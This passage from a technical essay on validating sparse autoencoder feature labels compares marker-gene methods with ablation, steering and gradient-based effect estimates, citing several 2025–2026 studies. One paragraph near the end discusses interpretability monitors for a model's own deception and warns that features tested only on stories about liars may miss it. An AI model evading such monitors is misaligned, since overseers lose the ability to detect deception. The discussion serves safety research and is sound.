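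In the scFeatureLens results for multiDGD, some terms appear over 2,500 times, in nearly half of the active features. These are mostly general terms for immune responses and signalling. Such broad terms can hide useful detail. In the study by Claye and colleagues, an immunologist labelled one scVI feature "plasmacytoid dendritic cells", a rare type of immune cell, while the enrichment test returned "positive regulation of immune response". Both labels may be correct, but the immunologist's is far more useful.

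The model and the test may also draw on overlapping data. scFeatureLens runs its t-tests on the model's predicted expression values, not on the measured counts. The model computes those predictions from the same internal representation that the SAE breaks into features, so high-activation and zero-activation cells are almost certain to differ. Using measured counts would only partly help, because the activations are computed from those counts, just as clusters are in double dipping.

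The Gene Ontology adds outside information because it wasn't built from the model's features. But the usual enrichment test wrongly treats genes as independent. If 15 genes always rise together, a list that includes one will tend to include the rest, so almost any grouping of cells could produce an enriched list, including one based on a random direction in the model. Running the same test on random directions, or on a model with shuffled weights, would show how many enriched terms to expect if the SAE contributed nothing.

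Choosing well-labelled features can inflate results too. Kendiukhov first switched off features that he had selected for their strong annotations, and in one set of runs, 52.4% of the links between features joined two that shared a catalogue term. When he instead drew 20 features at random from those with annotations, the share was 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another. This was still 2.5 to 3.1 times the rate expected by chance, so the links are real, but selecting for strong annotations had roughly doubled the first figure.

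### What carries over to language

No catalogue lists every concept in a body of text, but partial ones exist. A program can identify the script or the programming language, and documents often come with a date, an author or a subject heading. Researchers could use these to check the language models that grade labels. If a model's precision for "written in Arabic script" is close to the program's, that is some reason to trust the model on concepts of similar difficulty, but weaker evidence for concepts such as deception, which no program can identify.

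Simon and Zou's domain-based recall also suits text. A feature for legal contracts may be active on only one or two words per page, so its recall would be close to zero if counted by token but might be perfect if counted by document. Researchers who publish a label should state which unit they used and whether the feature marks the whole passage or only a point in it.

Lindsey and colleagues reviewed every disputed region and reported how many fell into each category. Researchers can also check a feature label in a similar way, by reading a random sample of the snippets where the feature and the annotator disagree and reporting how many were the annotator's mistakes. The person reading the snippets should not know whether the feature or the annotator flagged each one.

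Changing the input is easier to adapt to text than the catalogues are. A researcher could take a snippet that activates a feature and replace its phrases, one at a time, with those from a similar snippet that doesn't. This is messier with text than with gene counts, because a swapped phrase can break the grammar and, in most language models, can change the activations on every later token. It would be safer to use edits that a person has checked for sense, such as changing "Golden Gate Bridge" to "Brooklyn Bridge" while leaving the rest of the sentence alone.

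The results on transcription factors are a reason for caution about inferring from accurate feature labels that a model represents what causes what. Text about fire often mentions smoke, for example, so a model might have a feature for each, and the two might often be active together. Both labels could be accurate without the model representing that fire causes smoke. To test whether it does, a researcher would need text in which the usual association fails, such as a story about a fire that gives off no smoke.

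## When a label fits the inputs but not the effects

Biologists recognise B cells by *MS4A1*, but mice that lack this gene still produce B cells. B cell identity depends largely on another gene, *PAX5*, without which developing cells never become mature B cells. *MS4A1* is still a good marker, because a marker only has to show which cells belong to the type.

A feature label can be just as modest and mean only that the feature is active on a certain kind of text, but people often take it to mean the model uses the feature for the named concept. If a circuit diagram shows a "Texas" feature contributing to the answer "Austin", the explanation depends on this stronger reading. Precision, sensitivity and tests on new text support only the modest reading, and even knockoffs only guard against false associations.

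### The argument for the stronger reading

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part definition by Freiesleben. Part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role of the concept in the network's predictions. For an SAE feature, the argument could run as follows:

1. The feature is active on text with the concept and rarely on other text.
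2. Changing the feature's activation changes the model's output.
3. The change in output involves the concept.
4. Therefore, the model uses the feature for the concept.

Ordinary labelling tests only the first premise. The second, which concerns the feature's effects, can fail even if the first is true, because an SAE learns to rebuild the whole activation vector, including parts that later layers may not use. Claye and colleagues swapped genes to find out what influences a feature, so their swaps don't test the second premise.

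The third premise is hard to test because a model can use a concept without mentioning it. A feature for French text might make the model reply in French without mentioning France. A judge who looked only for mentions of France in the output would wrongly conclude that the feature had nothing to do with French.

The evidence for the second premise can also be misleading in both directions. Researchers usually change a feature by ablation, which sets its activation to zero, or by steering, which adds a multiple of its direction to the activation vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary and steering as evidence that it is sufficient, in both cases only under the conditions tested.

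*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, notes that ablating one feature can miss its role when other features represent the same concept. The study uses steering instead, but adds that steering creates activations the model doesn't normally have. Strong enough steering could therefore produce an effect that the feature never has in ordinary use.

Ablation and steering can disagree completely. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small artificial network whose concepts were all known. Such a network can store two rare concepts in opposite directions along one line. An SAE feature on that line is active for only one of them, because activations can't be negative. But researchers often ignore the sign when they match features to concepts, which would match this feature to both. Ablating the feature has no effect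 on the second concept, although steering backwards along the feature's direction still produces it.

In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 and found one such feature among seven matches, which is too small a sample to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

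### What feature scores predict about effects

A small example shows why activations alone can't reveal a feature's effect. Suppose two features have activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every text anyone has examined, and the model's output is

$$F = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

On those texts the second term is zero, so the output is the same whatever $t$ is. But raising $x_1$ by 1 while holding $x_2$ fixed changes the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative. No correlation, rank-sum test or regression on these texts could determine $t$.

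Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which applies whenever an intervention moves the activation vector in a direction along which the observed texts don't vary. In their experiments, over 99.9% of a typical steering push was in such directions. The figure is this high partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and a larger collection of text would vary in more directions.

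Researchers can get the missing information from the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the rate at which the model's output changes with each entry of the activation vector. If an intervention changes the vector by $\Delta$, its predicted effect is the average of $\Delta \cdot \nabla F$ over the prompts. Computing this takes one backward pass per prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with five scores based on activations: correlation, a rank-sum test, the difference in average activation, a regression slope, and FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for dependence between features. They used one SAE for each of four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) and eleven tasks, including naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

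In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first changes this to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The example had to come from a task on which the gradient method did better, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

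The broader comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. For each, Guo and colleagues steered the features that FDFI had selected and checked whether each score ranked the feature with the strongest effect first. They scaled the steering either to the normal variation along a feature's direction or to the feature's highest activation.

| Ranked by | Push of one standard deviation | Push of one maximum activation | Push of five maximum activations |
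|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI | 4 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Regression slope | 2 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| Gradient | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Random choice, on average | 3.3 of 28 | 3.3 of 28 | 3.3 of 28 |

FDFI and the regression slope did about as well as random choice. The gradient's perfect result for small pushes was expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push, and both measurements used the same prompts. Its result at one maximum activation is more informative. At five times that strength, the gradient was little better than chance, so it can't replace a direct measurement of the effect when steering that hard.

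The table may be unfair to FDFI because every candidate had already passed FDFI's test. A second experiment suggests that FDFI is good at finding relevant features but bad at ranking them. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated them together on held-out prompts. The average effect, in standard deviations of the log-probability, ranged across the four models from 0.31 to 2.17 for the gradient method, 0.10 to 0.79 for FDFI and 0.03 to 0.24 for the rank-sum test. The gradient method beat the rank-sum test in all 28 combinations and FDFI in 23, though its average lead over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks.

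The gradient method had an advantage because it chose its features to maximise this kind of effect. Still, the rank-sum test had a weak result here even though it was among the best methods for finding marker genes, so a test that is good at finding markers can be poor at finding features that change the output.

The gradient also predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 91% to 97% of single-feature ablations, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression scored below chance mostly because it used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

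### Choosing features for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if the model converted it directly into word predictions. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this raises the model's probability of producing the highest-ranked of the 20.

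They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few features had both. One feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature that promoted "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

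The input score doesn't measure whether a label is accurate. A feature that activates on "don't" and promotes "stop" would score zero, even though "the word 'don't'" would describe its inputs perfectly. The low overlap between the two scores therefore shows that features often respond to one thing and promote another, but not that their labels are wrong.

The output score is useful for choosing features to steer with. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in their abstract, but that is relative to lower scores published earlier. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked much better,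 scoring about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. It suggests adding other features that a concept is split across, since these can work about as well.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how well labels predicted activations on held-out text and how well a sample of 100 features per SAE worked for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

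We can infer little about individual features from this modest correlation. One SAE could have better labels and better steering than another on average, even if its best-labelled features were its worst for steering. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between label scores and an intervention-based measure.

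Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 using the output score. They tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the gain.

The correlation between label quality and the percentage gain from selection was −0.07, which the paper interprets as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. This doesn't follow, because the gain is not the steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score can have a large percentage gain and still be worse for steering.

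### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also write labels from what a feature promotes. One method uses a single matrix multiplication to find the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses, then gives them to a language model. The other amplifies the feature on 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

They tested these labels and ordinary ones on thousands of features from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed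 a third of the time.

Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, but even the best labels passed only about two-thirds of output tests for some SAEs and 45% to 50% for others.

Both tests are fairly easy to pass. A label can pass the input test even if four of the five sentences fail to activate the feature, so passing is weak evidence of sensitivity. In the output test, the alternatives are random features rather than closely related ones, so a label that is too broad could easily pass.

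Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. The output label was broader for 23, and the labels for the other 23 described different aspects that made sense together. One feature in the paper is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Each label describes only part of the feature, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

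Labels based on effects can also describe features that have no known activating examples. Texts made from the tokens that such features promote or suppress activated 62% of a sample of supposedly dead features in SAEs on the model's main activation vector, and 9% in SAEs on another part of the model. Some features therefore seem dead only because the text collection lacks examples that activate them.

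### The sensitivity and specificity of an intervention

An intervention can fail to change the intended behaviour or can change something else. By analogy with the earlier measures, its sensitivity is the share of relevant cases in which the intended behaviour changes. Its specificity is the share of other cases in which behaviour stays the same.

For example, Feature A is active on 600 of the 1,000 snippets that contain its concept and on 200 of the 999,000 that don't. Suppose researchers ablate it to remove the concept's influence on the model. Ablation does nothing where the feature is inactive, so its sensitivity is at most 60%. If behaviour changes as intended on 450 of the snippets that contain the concept, sensitivity is 45%. Even if ablation disturbs the model on all 200 snippets where the feature is active without the concept, specificity is 99.98%. These figures assume that the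 researchers remove only the feature's own contribution, as Guo and colleagues do, and don't replace the whole activation vector with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

Unlike ablation, steering at every token changes the activation vector even where the feature is inactive. If this disturbs 1% of the snippets without the concept, it causes 9,990 unwanted changes. A feature with high precision can therefore be safe to ablate but cause many side effects when used for steering.

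Choosing how hard to push is somewhat like choosing a threshold, because a stronger push is more likely to produce the intended change but also more likely to damage the rest of the output, as when the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school". AxBench measures both effects by rating whether the concept appears, whether the response follows the instructions and whether it is fluent. It takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

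A single steering strength may not suit every prompt. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering on Llama 3.1 but found the results sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Researchers should therefore report both an intervention's average effect and the share of prompts on which it worked. Specificity is harder to establish in a language model than in Bal's artificial network, where every other concept was known, because researchers can check only for the side effects they think of.

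### When a label needs causal evidence

A label that describes inputs is enough for searching and sorting text. Someone looking for articles about watermelons needs a feature with good precision and sensitivity, whether or not the model ever uses it. Guo and colleagues likewise regard activation-based scores as useful for finding candidate features, but they think claims about an intervention need evidence about that intervention.

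Explaining a model involves causal claims, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* argues that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. This seems right, and it applies to circuit diagrams even when researchers have calculated every connection from effects. The feature labels in these diagrams usually come from activating examples, so the connections could be correct and the explanation still misleading. The single-cell models give a similar reason for caution, because they had many well-labelled features but showed little evidence of having learned which genes transcription factors control.

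The evidence a monitor needs depends on what it is meant to detect. A monitor for harmful requests only has to recognise certain text. A monitor for the model's own deception needs a feature that is active when the model deceives someone. A feature that is active on stories about liars may not be active then, so it has to be tested on examples of the model's own deception. Claiming that suppressing the feature prevents deception would also require causal evidence.

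A label could state which kind of evidence it has. No published standard seems to exist, but the feature for business competition and war could have an entry like this:

| Part of the label | Entry | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Active on | Text about business competition | Activation threshold, precision and sensitivity on new documents |
| Promotes | Words about war | Steering strength, prompts tested, share of successes and side effects |
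| Needed for | Not tested | Behaviour tested and the features ablated, alone or together |

Most existing labels would fill only the first row. A library could print "active on" before them, turning "Golden Gate Bridge" into "active on: Golden Gate Bridge". The second row is easy to start, since the output score needs only one run of the model on a short prompt. The third row takes more care. If ablating a feature changes nothing, the entry should read "no effect when ablated alone" rather than "not used", because another feature may have carried the same concept.
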